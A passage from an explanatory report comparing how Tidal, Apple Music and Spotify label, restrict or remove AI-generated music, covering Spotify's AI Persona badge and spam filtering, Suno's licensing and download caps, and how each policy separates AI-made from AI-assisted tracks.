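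According to the same document, incomplete songwriting credits may delay royalty payments, which gives suppliers a financial reason to get the credits right. Its entries for the AI tags list no such consequence. Wieduwilt reported in March that Apple had named no penalties for wrong tags, although it could reject or remove the music.

Apple has broader powers that would catch some undeclared AI music. Apple says in its style guide for suppliers that it may hide content that misleads customers by mimicking popular music, or repeated submissions of the same audio under slightly different titles or artist names. Suppliers can't undo this by resubmitting the music. These rules help against impersonators and some mass uploaders, but they wouldn't cover an original-sounding generated song under an invented name.

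Apple's fines for streaming fraud leave the same gap. The AI Musicpreneur, a trade newsletter, reports that they now range from 10% to 50% of earned royalties, compared with 5% to 25% before. The fines make it riskier to upload generated tracks and play them with bots, but they apply only to fake plays. A supplier who hides that a song was generated would owe nothing if real people listen to it.

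Apple also has not said publicly how certain a detection must be before the company challenges a supplier, or how a musician could contest a mistaken finding. It is unclear whether a distributor that repeatedly delivers undeclared music could lose access to Apple Music. The threat of losing access would probably matter more than any action against single tracks, because it would give distributors a reason to check uploads themselves.

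Apple could show how well the system works by publishing the share of new deliveries that arrive with a Track tag alongside the share that its detector identifies as fully AI-generated. In April it put the AI-generated share at more than a third, but it does not appear to have released the tagged share. If the tagged share is far below a third, many suppliers are not declaring AI-generated music.

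## Spotify's case for marking artist identity and limiting recommendations

Spotify concentrates on uploaders who deceive listeners or manipulate the royalty system. Tidal plans to delete music for being AI-generated, and Apple requires suppliers to declare it, but Spotify does neither. It announced its measures in stages between September 2025 and August 2026, and several apply whether or not AI made the music.

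### The rules of September 2025

In September 2025 Spotify announced new policies on impersonation, spam and disclosure. Under the impersonation policy, a track may imitate an artist's voice only if that artist has authorised it. Spotify also promised to put more resources into stopping people from uploading music to another artist's profile. According to Futurism, a suspicious single called "Silkymoon Light" appeared the next day under the name of Volcano Choir, a long-dormant side project of Bon Iver's Justin Vernon.

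The spam filter looks for mass uploads, duplicates, tricks that push tracks up search results, and artificially short tracks. MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform* explains that a play earns a royalty after 30 seconds, so a 31-second track can earn as much per play as a full song. The filter tags the offending tracks and uploaders, and Spotify stops recommending them. The company said it would introduce the filter cautiously to avoid penalising the wrong people.

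Spotify backed a standard format for disclosing AI use in a track's credits, developed through DDEX, which sets data standards for the music industry. Artists can use the credits to say whether AI contributed to the vocals, instruments or post-production. Unlike Apple's tags, the credits are voluntary, and Spotify promised not to rank a track lower because of them.

Spotify began showing AI Credits in April 2026, and by August it was receiving tens of thousands of them a day. Many musicians will evidently disclose AI use when they lose nothing by doing so. But Spotify has not said how many AI-made tracks arrive without a credit, so the figure does not show how often musicians fail to disclose AI use.

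### Checks on real artists

Artist Profile Protection relies on artists to catch music misattributed to them. Musicians can approve or reject a release before it appears under their name, Bushey (2026) reported in April in *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music*. The tool needs no AI detector because musicians know which recordings are theirs. Spotify was still testing it in October and plans to offer it to all artists by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026).

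On 30 April Spotify introduced Verified by Spotify, a green checkmark for artists it has judged to be real people. *Spotify Launches Verified by Spotify Badge to Help Listeners Identify Real Artists*, from That Eric Alper, lists three conditions: steady listening over time, a clean record under Spotify's policies, and signs of a real career such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts. Profiles that mainly represent an AI-generated artist were not eligible at launch.

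A verified musician may use AI, so CBS News was wrong to describe the checkmark as indicating whether a person or AI created a song. A real artist may also lack a checkmark. Spotify had verified more than 300,000 artists by October and says verified profiles cover over 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for, but a new band with no concerts and few fans could easily fall outside that group.

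Wieduwilt (2026) argues in *Spotify Verified by Spotify badge in 2026 excludes AI artists* that reviewers apply the AI rule inconsistently. They verified an act called angelbaby but not ai.mogen, a voice clone that the musician Imogen Heap agreed to. But ai.mogen's size may explain its missing checkmark. Wieduwilt also reports that Spotify uses a threshold of 10,000 monthly listeners to decide whom to review, and ai.mogen had 8,529.

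### How a profile gets the AI Persona badge

Spotify's listeners complained most about profiles that look human but turn out not to be, and verification left these unmarked. Spotify announced a badge for them on 11 August. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* defines an AI Persona as an artist with an "AI-generated photorealistic human-like identity". The definition describes acts like The Velvet Sundown, whose creators distributed AI-generated photos of imaginary band members (Fortune, 2026).

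Either the artist discloses the persona or Spotify identifies it, and the effect on recommendations is the same. The process works as follows:

1. **Self-disclosure.** Since 11 August, artists have been able to turn on an AI Persona setting in Spotify for Artists, the company's dashboard for musicians. They cannot turn it off again without contacting Spotify.
2. **Review.** Spotify also looks for undeclared personas, judging by the name and images on a profile. It started with profiles above an audience threshold that it has not published. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* reports that it uses human reviewers and "AI investigative tools".
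3. **Notice and appeal.** When reviewers apply a badge, Spotify notifies the artist, who can confirm it or appeal. Until the artist confirms it, the profile's About page reads "Likely AI Persona".
4. **Display.** Since mid-September, listeners have begun to see the badge on the profile, in search results and beside the artist's tracks in playlists. Tapping it shows whether the artist disclosed the persona or Spotify identified it.
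5. **Recommendations.** By default, Spotify leaves the artist's music out of editorial playlists and automatic suggestions. A listener who follows the artist may still receive it.

By October Spotify had badged thousands of profiles. It has also promised a button that will let listeners report suspected personas.

PPC Land (2026) considers the exclusion from recommendations a sanction, because most new listeners find an artist through playlists and suggestions. Appeals therefore matter a great deal to musicians who receive the badge by mistake. PPC Land notes that Spotify has not published its criteria for appeals or said how long they take, and has not promised that a successful appeal will restore recommendations.

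Uploaders gain very little from disclosing a persona. Below the audience threshold, an uploader who doesn't disclose will probably still be recommended, while one who does will not. Above it, an uploader who doesn't disclose gets a label with the word "Likely" and is excluded from recommendations, just as one who discloses is. Spotify hopes that people will disclose personas as readily as they submit AI Credits, but submitting credits doesn't exclude anyone from recommendations.

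The badge describes the artist's public identity and "doesn't mean that the music itself was AI-generated", according to Spotify's help page. The table applies this definition to invented examples.

| Profile | AI Persona badge? | Recommended to new listeners? |
|---|---|---|
| A real singer, shown in real photographs, releases fully AI-generated songs | No | Yes, unless Spotify judges the tracks to be spam or low-effort |
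| An invented singer with a photorealistic AI-generated face releases fully AI-generated songs | Yes | No |
| A human songwriter records every note but uses an AI-generated face as a public image | Probably | No, if badged |
| A cartoon rabbit, or a profile with only abstract art, releases fully AI-generated songs | No | Yes, unless Spotify judges the tracks to be spam or low-effort |

The songwriter's case is uncertain because Spotify has not explained how it treats a real performer who uses synthetic images. Many listeners will still take the badge to mean that the music is AI-generated, because most music on badged profiles presumably is.

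### What the 75 million and 50 million figures count

Neither of Spotify's most quoted figures is a count of AI-generated tracks. In September 2025 Spotify said it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months. It noted that generative AI had spread rapidly during that time, but it did not attribute all the tracks to AI. People can make duplicates and very short tracks without it. MusicRadar nevertheless described the tracks as AI-created. *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) and *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) are similar headlines. "Slop" is a common term for mass-produced, low-value AI content.

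Journalists have also applied the figure to later periods. Bushey used it for the 12 months before April 2026, and Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, used it for the year before October. Spotify repeated "more than 75 million" in a statement on 20 October 2026 without giving a period. The number has not changed in 13 months, so Spotify is probably reusing the old count. Even so, it is more than twice the 29 million tracks that Tidal expects to delete. Spotify removed its tracks for breaking rules about conduct, whereas Tidal will remove tracks because of how people made them.

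In its October statement, quoted in *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks* (River, 2026), Spotify also said that it had taken more than 50 million "slop and spam tracks" out of recommendations "this year alone". The figure covers most of 2026, and AI music presumably makes up much of it, since the statement refers to "AI-generated slop and spam" just beforehand, but Spotify did not give the share. These tracks are separate from the 75 million, and Spotify has not necessarily deleted them.

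According to the passage quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), Spotify finds such tracks by combining listener feedback with upload patterns, metadata and the results of several outside AI detectors. A detector's finding can count against a track, but Spotify says no single signal is enough. River describes only the listener feedback, such as which songs people skip.

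Combining signals should protect some human musicians whose songs listeners often skip. But if the system still makes a mistake, the musician may never find out. Spotify promises notice and an appeal to artists with an AI Persona badge, but it does not appear to have promised either to those whose tracks it stops recommending.

### Why Spotify targets deception and spam

Spotify argues that AI use in music is "a spectrum, not a binary". A producer might write and sing a song, then use AI to generate the strings and clean up the vocal. Labeling the whole song "AI" would mislead listeners about the singing, but they wouldn't know the origin of the strings if it had no label. AI Credits can record that the producer sang and that AI generated the strings. Sam Duboff, Spotify's head of artist marketing and policy, said in July that the line between AI music and other music was becoming harder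 to draw, TechCentral.ie reported.

It is simpler to judge whether a profile represents an actual human, and Spotify says it can "make a clear determination" about this. Listeners had told the company that they disliked discovering that a seemingly human artist was AI-generated. The badge addresses that complaint without requiring Spotify to decide how much AI use is acceptable.

Spotify's other main argument is that the worst harms come from what uploaders do. Cloning a voice exploits a singer's identity, and mass uploads compete for attention and royalties with musicians who follow the rules. Spotify says it had fought spam for a decade before AI made the problem worse, and that its growing payouts, from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, attract more abuse. Uploading the same human-made track a thousand times does the same kind of harm as uploading a thousand generated tracks,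 while a songwriter who openly uses a generator and finds willing listeners deceives nobody. Rules about conduct, an approach Houghton sums up as "anti-fraud rather than anti-AI", can target both kinds of spam without penalizing the songwriter, which a ban on AI-generated music cannot do.

Spotify also expects AI detection to get harder as generators improve, so it is wary of relying on detectors alone. PPC Land adds that a profile's name and portrait do not change when a new music generator comes out, so reviewers can judge them without constantly updating an audio detector. Image generators are improving too, which may make portraits harder to judge, but reviewers can also look for concerts and other evidence of a real person outside the recordings.

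Spotify treats AI-generated music the same as other music when it pays royalties, but not when it chooses what to promote. In 2025 the company wrote, in a sentence mainly about royalties, that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it". By August 2026 it was tuning its algorithms "to highlight authentic human artists". Houghton reports that legitimate streams of AI-generated music still earn standard royalties. Spotify's position is that people may publish and earn money from such music, but that invented human artists are not entitled to free promotion.

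### Profiles the badge misses

The main criticism of the AI Persona badge is that most mass-produced AI music does not need a fake human persona. The Irish music site Nialler9 argues that the uploaders who drain the royalty pool specialise in ambient, lo-fi, sleep and focus music, with abstract cover art and no persona. Such profiles do not meet the badge's definition. A human-looking profile can also avoid the badge by using a real photograph. Tubefilter's *Spotify is cracking down on AI slop* (2026) concludes that the policy depends on the person uploading the tracks rather than on the tracks' content.

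The audience threshold leaves another gap. PPC Land points out that Spotify reviews the most popular profiles first, while most AI-generated tracks are on profiles that few people visit. Spotify responds that the badges will cover the vast majority of the profiles listeners see. That priority is sensible if the aim is to avoid misleading people, since rarely visited profiles can mislead only a few.

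Spotify can also answer much of the criticism about faceless profiles by pointing to its other measures. Its spam filter applies whether or not a profile has a persona, so it should catch an anonymous account that uploads hundreds of sleep tracks. Spotify has also stopped recommending 50 million tracks, which suggests that it acts against such music on a large scale.

This reply is less convincing for background music that people leave playing. Someone who falls asleep to a playlist won't skip a generated track, so Spotify gets less warning from listener behaviour than it would with a pop song. An uploader who releases a modest number of such tracks may avoid both the badge and the spam filter.

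The reply does not help with a real person who presents generated vocals as their own singing. Spotify justified the badge by saying that listeners dislike finding out that an apparently human artist is AI-generated. Many would presumably feel the same about a real artist whose voice is generated. Spotify refers people who want to know how a track was made to AI Credits, but an artist who wants to hide the use of AI will not submit them.

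Outside sites have started to give listeners information about AI music that Spotify does not. 404 Media describes SoullessMusic, a database of suspected AI acts, and SlopTracker, which estimates how likely a song is to be AI-generated. SoullessMusic listed an act called Slime Dot as "almost certainly AI" after analysing three tracks and noting how quickly the act released music. SlopTracker estimated a 95% chance that Suno had generated one of the act's songs. But such sites can wrongly label a human musician as AI, without the notice and appeal that Spotify offers with its badge.

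SlopTracker also claims that 49 AI music uploaders have taken roughly $2.5 million in earnings from real musicians, according to Tubefilter. The estimate assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to human artists. If the figure is roughly right, these uploaders have earned an average of about $50,000 each, which suggests that some generated music earns substantial income on Spotify.

### Selling AI remixes

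Spotify restricts some AI-generated music but plans to sell subscribers a tool for making more. Users will be able to turn a folk song into a dance track, for example, or make it sound as if another artist is singing it. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) cites an October report in the *Financial Times* that Spotify was planning to launch the tool in the first quarter of 2027 and considering charging $4 to $5 a month on top of a subscription. Neither the date nor the price was final.

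Spotify announced a licence with Universal Music Group on 21 May. It has since signed others with the music publisher Kobalt, with Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, and with Merlin, which represents independent labels. It was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October. Each artist also has to opt in, even if their label has signed. One person told the *Financial Times* that current stars have been harder to persuade than some veterans.

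The lack of artists may delay the launch. Spotify's finance chief, Christian Luiga, said in November that the company believed the product was ready but that launching with too few artists made no sense (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an*). Luiga gave no launch date and said Universal was working to persuade its musicians.

Spotify presents the tool as a new source of income for artists, especially older ones. Its co-chief executive Gustav Söderström said a fan's remix "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". Luiga said remixes would earn money from the pool like any other song. Under the reported plan, the royalties would go to the original artists.

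However, a larger share for one artist means a smaller share for others. In the earlier example of a €7 million pool and 1 billion streams, a singer with 1 million streams earned €7,000. If fans play remixes of the singer's songs 500,000 times instead of other artists' music, the singer earns €10,500 and the other artists lose a total of €3,500. The add-on fee could cover that loss if Spotify puts enough of it into the pool. Luiga said only that Spotify would charge for the feature in a way that preserved margins for the company and its partners.

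This arithmetic supports the warning in Creative Bloq's *The Spotify AI remixing controversy is about more than just music* that opting in could become an economic necessity if songs that fans can remix attract more plays and playlist places than other songs. The article also warns that remixes may crowd out original music, which is similar to Tidal's complaint about generated tracks.

Creative Bloq also contrasts Spotify's campaign against AI slop with its plan to charge for AI remixes. PPC Land observes that the two are compatible under Spotify's own principles, because the company objects to deception and unauthorised copying, and the remixes will have the artists' consent. But the remix tool gives Spotify a commercial reason to avoid a general ban on AI music, since it would be awkward to delete songs for being AI-generated while charging customers to make AI remixes.

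In 2025 Spotify also defended its neutrality by writing that it "does not create or own music". That defense will be harder to maintain once Spotify supplies the software that makes the remixes. The company does not appear to have announced whether those remixes will carry AI Credits.

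## The case made by AI music companies and their users

Tidal's ban affects Suno more than any other company, because Tidal attributes 94% of its tagged tracks to Suno's generator. Neither Suno, its rival Udio, nor the distributors that carry AI-generated music appear to have commented publicly on the ban by 6 December. Catlin (2026), in *A Major Music Streaming Service Announces Sweeping AI Music Ban*, calls Suno a "full-blown villain in the music industry" but quotes no reply from the company. This section therefore bases the case against removal on what these companies and their users said earlier in 2026 about AI music in general or about Tidal's milder June policy.

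Suno's users upload the thousands of songs a day that Catlin's article attributes to companies like Suno. The company's defence depends on this distinction between it and its users.

### Suno's defence

The fullest account of Suno's position is *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026), which Mikey Shulman, the company's co-founder and chief executive, published on 6 August. Shulman wants far more people to enjoy making music, and writes that most songs on Suno are personal, such as a lullaby for a child or a song for a partner. Someone who can't sing or pay for studio time can make a song by typing a request, and a basic subscription costs $8 to $10 a month. Suno says more than 100 million people have used it and over 2 million pay for it (Axios, *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

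This is a good argument for generators but a weak one against Tidal's ban. The lullaby stays on Suno whether or not Tidal would accept it, and Shulman concedes that many people may never release such songs. Suno now bars free-tier users from putting the songs they download on streaming services, so Tidal's ban mostly affects Suno's paying subscribers who want strangers to hear their music.

Shulman contrasts personal songs with the use of AI to "mass export content", and Suno has tried to make mass exporting harder. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* reports that from 3 September the company capped downloads at 20 a month for Pro subscribers and 60 for Premier subscribers, who pay $24 to $30. Free users get seven in total. Subscribers can buy more downloads, and Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the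 company's production software.

If these caps worked, streaming services would have less reason to delete anything, but Tidal's figures are not encouraging. AI-generated tracks made up 43% of its deliveries over a 90-day period that fell almost entirely after 3 September, and their share peaked at over 60% on 6 November. Some of these tracks may have been songs that uploaders had downloaded before the caps. But 2 million subscribers with 20 downloads each could still export 40 million songs a month, while Tidal expects to refuse only about 2.5 million submissions a month. The caps can restrain heavy users, but the total could still grow substantially.

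Shulman also promised audio watermarks and fingerprints, which would help distributors and streaming services recognise Suno's output and combat fraud. Music Business Worldwide notes that the European Union's AI Act gave existing generators until 2 December to embed machine-readable markers in their output. Shulman says these tools should not be used to judge whether a song is "sufficiently human". Tidal could still use them that way, since a reliable watermark would make it easier to find the recordings it wants to delete.

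### What people who make AI music say

The press does not seem to have covered any AI music maker's response to the ban itself. Some responded to the June policy, under which Tidal withheld royalties and direct fan payments from fully AI-generated music. Zinstrel, a newsletter about AI music, had no general objection to Tidal's crackdown and mainly wanted a clearer definition of "AI-generated" (*TIDAL Says Fully AI-Generated Music Won't Earn Royalties*, 2026).

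An unnamed AI music maker who commented on that article described generating many pieces of audio, cutting fragments from them, layering and rearranging the fragments, mixing the result and sometimes putting parts of it through the generator again. Every fragment may come from AI, but a person has chosen and arranged them all. The maker said that electronic musicians also work with presets, sequencers and samples, and nobody denies that they are the authors of their records. Another commenter called classifying music by its tools "lazy and shortsighted" and compared it to banning synthesizers.

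The comparison with synthesizers fits someone who works this way, but not someone who types one line and uploads the result. A synthesizer player usually still has to decide what to play, whereas a generator will supply the tune, words and singing if nobody else does. Users can also make real decisions in their prompts. Axios reports that Suno's latest models let users change a single lyric or chorus and start from their own audio. However, a streaming service receives only the finished recording, which may give little sign of how much work went into it.

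Tidal said in June that royalties should go to works "directly produced, written, and performed by people", 404 Media reported. By that standard, choosing and arranging generated fragments might count as producing a work but hardly as performing it. By November, though, Tidal was mainly objecting to the volume of uploads, and someone who spends a month on a track adds almost nothing to that volume. This is the best reason to restrict mass uploading and leave careful AI musicians alone. Doing so would be difficult in practice because Tidal would have to judge the effort behind millions of recordings, whereas software can at least try to detect AI-generated audio.

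Many AI musicians may not expect the ban to apply to them. Zinstrel cites a report by the Sonic Intelligence Academy on "serious charted AI music creators", 90.4% of whom use Suno. Only 19% classify their work as fully AI-generated, and the rest call it AI-assisted or a hybrid of human and AI work. Tidal's detector may not agree with how these musicians describe their own work. Musicians with charting songs are also unrepresentative of the people behind Tidal's tagged tracks, almost all of which had no recent plays.

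The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that Suno turns rough ideas into demos, which Gatie then finishes with producers. Tidal would presumably count the finished songs as AI-assisted and keep them. Gatie also lets fans remix songs on Suno, but Suno's terms restrict remixes to personal, non-commercial use, so fans should not be sending them to Tidal.

Both Zinstrel and the AI music maker objected most strongly to the block on direct payments. A tip comes from a fan who has seen the AI label and wants to pay anyway, and it takes nothing from the royalty pool. Tidal does not appear to have answered this point. The ban goes further by also removing the song itself, though makers have other outlets. Zinstrel mentions Souna, a streaming service for AI music that plans to help its artists earn money, and a music marketplace that the AI audio company ElevenLabs opened in March.

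### AI acts with real audiences

Some AI acts have an audience, including The Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust, which have millions of listens on Spotify. In June 2026, Breaking Rust's biography on Tidal described its music as AI-generated country. The Velvet Sundown had no biography there, although its website includes the joke that it exists to "confuse music journalists".

404 Media called The Velvet Sundown's cover of "I Will Always Love You" atrocious, but streaming services do not usually delete songs for being bad. If listeners know a song is AI-generated and play it anyway, a ban overrides their choice without protecting them from deception.

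Play counts don't show how many listeners made that choice. Some may not have known that AI made the song, others may have heard it once in a playlist, and some plays may have come from bots. Deezer's figures put fully AI-generated music at 1% to 3% of all streams on the service. If 85% of those streams are fake, as Deezer's figures also suggest, real listening makes up only roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Apple's estimate of less than 0.5% is similar. On a large service, even that small share could amount to a great many people.

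Deezer's numbers also support the argument that services can punish fraud without removing honest releases. Deezer identifies fake streams and excludes them from royalty payments, while songs with real listeners stay up. Tidal could reply that AI-generated tracks kept arriving even though it was already removing fraudulent AI music under its June rules. But that objection is about clutter, which deleting a popular AI act does very little to reduce.

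### Who has licensed what

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio for copyright infringement. Since October 2025 some of these disputes have ended in licences, and other rightsholders have signed deals too. The agreements differ most on whether users can take their songs out of the generator's app.

| Generator | Rightsholder | Announced | What the deal covers | Can songs leave the app? |
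|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | Universal | October 2025 | A subscription service for customising, streaming and sharing music | No |
| Udio | Warner | November 2025 | Recordings and music publishing | No |
| Suno | Warner | November 2025 | Training on music that Warner selects | Yes, within download caps |
| Suno | BMG | August 2026 | Adding BMG's music to Suno's models | Yes, within download caps |
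| Suno | Believe, including TuneCore | September 2026 | Adding music from participating artists and labels | Yes, within download caps |
| ElevenLabs | Universal | September 2026 | A platform for remixes and mashups of songs by participating artists | Not announced |

Universal calls the closed arrangement a "walled garden" (Music Business Worldwide, *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*). Warner's licence came with similar restrictions (Music Business Worldwide, *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*). Udio has since signed the independent-label group Merlin and the publisher Kobalt. ElevenLabs (2026) says its platform with Universal is still in development. Another start-up, Klay Vision, has licences from all three majors and plans a streaming service of its own.

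Universal's case for closed platforms resembles Tidal's case for a ban. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, argues that if fans can post AI versions of an artist's songs on Spotify or Apple Music, those versions will compete with the artist. Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, replied in February by calling for "open studios". He said that if the industry had locked music into closed systems over the past 25 years, "we wouldn't have streaming as we know it", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* (2026). In an open letter quoted by Complete Music Update, creator groups responded that earlier technologies distributed music, whereas Suno "appropriates and plunders" it.

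The ban matters little to Udio because it disabled downloads in October 2025, after giving users 48 hours to save their work. This may partly explain why so few of the tracks Tidal has tagged come from companies other than Suno. Suno's open approach depends on outside services accepting its users' music, so a ban by a larger service than Tidal could seriously damage it.

### Whether licensed training weakens the case for removal

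On 9 September Suno replaced all its models with a new generation, v6. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and on data about which of two versions of a song its users preferred. It used nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing over the earlier models. Suno has admitted in that lawsuit to taking training audio from YouTube.

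Tidal justified its ban by saying that AI-generated tracks bury musicians' work and impersonate artists. Licensed training does not prevent either, though it does address a separate complaint, that Suno built its product on music it had not paid for. A song from a licensed model takes up as much space in a list of new releases as one from an unlicensed model. Suno blocks requests for songs in the style of a named artist, but an uploader can still put a real artist's name on the finished track.

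Licensing bears more directly on whether generated songs should earn royalties, a question Tidal left open in June. Suno now gives its partners a share of its revenue and leaves them to divide it among their artists, which makes it harder to argue that generated songs only take money from musicians. But The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* found no payment structure yet for artists who join Suno's planned opt-in products. Musicians whose labels have not signed with Suno receive nothing from these deals, but a popular v6 song would still reduce their share of a streaming service's royalty pool.

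An exemption for licensed models would also spare only a minority of the tracks that Tidal plans to delete. Tidal receives 80,000 to 85,000 AI-generated tracks a day, which amounts to a little over 6 million between 9 September and 24 November. The other 21 million or so tagged tracks presumably arrived before v6 existed. The exemption would matter more for future deliveries, because every new Suno song now comes from v6.

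Some distributors already decide whether to accept AI music based on whether its generator is licensed. AI Musicpreneur (2026) reports that in April Believe, TuneCore's owner, blocked music made with Suno, using detection software that it calls 99% reliable. Believe reversed that policy in September when it became Suno's partner. Unchained Music (2026), another distributor, said in May that it would refuse music from Suno and Mureka, another generator, because neither was fully licensed. Roo Knows (2026), a newsletter that tracks Suno's prices, says v6 songs can now be distributed through Believe and TuneCore. If so, TuneCore could send a fully AI-generated song to Spotify but would have to withhold it from Tidal. Boles expects distributors to choose between tagging such tracks honestly and leaving Tidal's detector to find them.

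The ban is hardest to defend when the rightsholder is the one releasing AI-generated music. According to *What If We're Wrong About Suno?* (Zinstrel, 2026), Warner is already releasing music made with Suno. If one of those recordings is fully AI-generated, Tidal will apparently refuse it, even though Warner licensed the model and chose to publish the song. Tidal could not call such a release unauthorised, but it could still say that its subscribers want music made by people and that it may choose what to stock. Even the commenter who mentioned synthesizers accepted that Tidal had the right to set rules for its own store.

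## Where each policy draws the line between AI-made and AI-assisted music

Tidal will delete a recording only if AI made all of it. Apple requires a tag if AI made a material part of a recording, while Spotify's AI Persona badge depends on who the artist appears to be. Tidal can therefore delete a song that Apple Music labels and Spotify leaves unmarked.

### The wording of the three tests

By 9 August, Tidal was applying its rules to "recordings that are wholly generated using generative artificial intelligence". It had explained in June that "wholly" meant AI had made every component of the track, but it has not listed the components. Read literally, the definition would not cover a generated song if somebody had added a single tambourine part. This narrow test suits the policy's original target, which Tidal described in June as "text-prompted AI music generation", according to TechRadar.

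Tidal does not seem to have changed this definition in November. The limits Houghton reported the day after the announcement match those on the August help page. Only the penalty changed, from a badge and no royalties to deletion.

An earlier edit to the help page may matter more, because it narrowed the test from the whole song to the audio. At the end of June, Tidal defined AI-generated "music". By 9 August, it had replaced that word with "recordings" and added the exception for compositions. A composition is the words and tune of a song, while a recording is one performance of it.

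Apple's test is whether AI generated "a material portion" of the content. Its August email also used the phrase "materially generated using AI". Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026) followed that phrase with "whatever that means". "Material" could refer to quantity or to importance. A generated lead vocal may be only one of 30 layers in a mix but the one most listeners notice, while a generated background chord may last the whole song unnoticed. Apple has not said which it would count, so two distributors acting in good faith could tag the same song differently.

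Apple labels the parts of a release separately. Music Business Worldwide reports that suppliers apply the Track tag to individual tracks and the Artwork tag to the whole album. If a band uses AI to generate one song on a ten-song album, only that song needs the Track tag.

Spotify's badge applies to an artist with an "AI-generated photorealistic human-like identity". When Spotify announced the badge, it said listeners must be able to trust that the artist "is who they say they are", Fortune reported. A musician can meet that standard even if all their music is AI-generated.

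### Five songs under the three policies

The table assumes that suppliers answer truthfully and that no song involves spam, fraud or impersonation. Only the fourth song appears under an invented face, and only the fifth is assumed to have AI-generated cover art.

| Song | Tidal | Apple Music | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unedited song from one prompt | Deleted or refused | Stays, with Track and Composition tags | Stays, with no badge |
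| A person's lyrics, set to music and sung by a generator | Unclear, but probably deleted or refused | Stays, with Track and Composition tags | Stays, with no badge |
| A human recording with generated backing vocals | Stays | Stays; unclear whether it needs a Track tag | Stays, with no badge |
| A human recording released under an invented AI face | Stays | Stays, with a Persona tag; unclear whether listeners will see a label | Stays; unclear, but probably badged and not recommended |
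| A human recording with AI cover art | Stays | Stays, with an Artwork tag | Stays, with no badge |

Tidal objects mainly to the volume of AI-made music, while Spotify is mainly concerned with deception. Tidal deletes the first song, which was made from one prompt, but Spotify may recommend it like any other. Spotify probably stops recommending the fourth, a human recording with an invented face, but Tidal leaves it alone.

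On Apple Music, the first two songs need the same tags because both tunes were AI-generated. The word "material" doesn't make clear when generated backing vocals need a tag. A faint harmony in one chorus probably doesn't, but a generated choir that is the main part of the chorus probably does. Apple lets the supplier decide the cases in between. Spotify would let the musician disclose the harmony or the choir in its AI Credits but would not require it.

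Apple has the clearer rule on invented faces, since its definition of the Persona tag does not exempt a real singer who hides behind one. But Apple added the tag in October, after announcing its "Made With AI" label in August, and does not appear to have said whether the tag will produce a label. A release with the invented face on its album cover also needs an Artwork tag.

Apple's rules cover AI-made cover art as well as music. Its specification illustrates the Artwork tag with sample data for *Medúlla*, a 2004 album by Björk. The same data credits human singers, an engineer and a producer. Tidal's policy doesn't cover artwork, and Spotify's mostly doesn't either, unless the picture makes an invented person look like the artist.

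### When a person writes the words and a generator sings them

Suppose a songwriter writes lyrics, pastes them into Suno and releases the result unchanged. Under Tidal's June definition, the songwriter had a good argument that AI had not made the whole song, since words are a component of music. That argument is much weaker now that the definition refers to recordings, because Suno generated every sound in this one.

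Tidal will keep a band's recording of an AI-written song because the band made the recording. By the same reasoning, it presumably would not exempt an AI-generated recording because a person wrote the words and tune.

Boles reads the ban differently, writing that tracks stay where a human artist "still writes, performs or produces". That would allow the songwriter's track, but it is Boles's summary, not Tidal's wording. In June, Tidal said royalties should go to works that people had "directly produced, written, and performed". Because that sentence joins the three with "and", lyrics alone would not have been enough to qualify.

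Tidal's two checks could also disagree about the song. Tidal rejects a track if its metadata identifies it as made solely by AI tools, but a distributor who knows that a person wrote the lyrics could truthfully leave that statement out. The audio detector would still find a synthetic voice and instruments and mark the track as fully AI-generated. A better detector would not resolve the disagreement, because the result would already be correct about the sound, and the audio does not show who wrote the lyrics.

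Songwriting credits could supply the missing information, but they are easy to fake. If Tidal accepted human lyrics as a defence, anyone uploading thousands of generated songs could enter a name in the lyrics field and keep them all on the service. Tidal therefore has a practical reason to judge the recording alone, though this disadvantages people who did write their own lyrics.

These songwriters may have no way to appeal, because Tidal's appeal form is only for artists who made the recording without AI. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) found that the help page still stated this restriction on 25 November, after the ban was public.

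The rule could affect many people who use AI music generators carefully. In the survey of charting AI musicians that Zinstrel cited, only 19% classified their work as fully AI-generated, but some of the others may contribute only the lyrics. A songwriter who wants to stay on Tidal could sing over the generated backing. Tidal's rules would allow that recording because AI would have made most of it but not all.

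Tidal has not stated whether lyrics count as a component. Until it does, songwriters cannot tell from the published rules whether Tidal will remove a release, and its reviewers have no public standard for deciding disputes.

### Shared labels, credits and chart rules

Record companies and standards bodies are trying to agree on common terms. In July 2026 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents US record companies, and IFPI, which represents the industry worldwide, proposed two labels, "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". Having two labels would let listeners tell apart a song made from one prompt and a band's recording with a little AI in it, which Apple's single "Made With AI" label may not do. It would also require everyone to agree on where AI assistance ends and AI generation begins.

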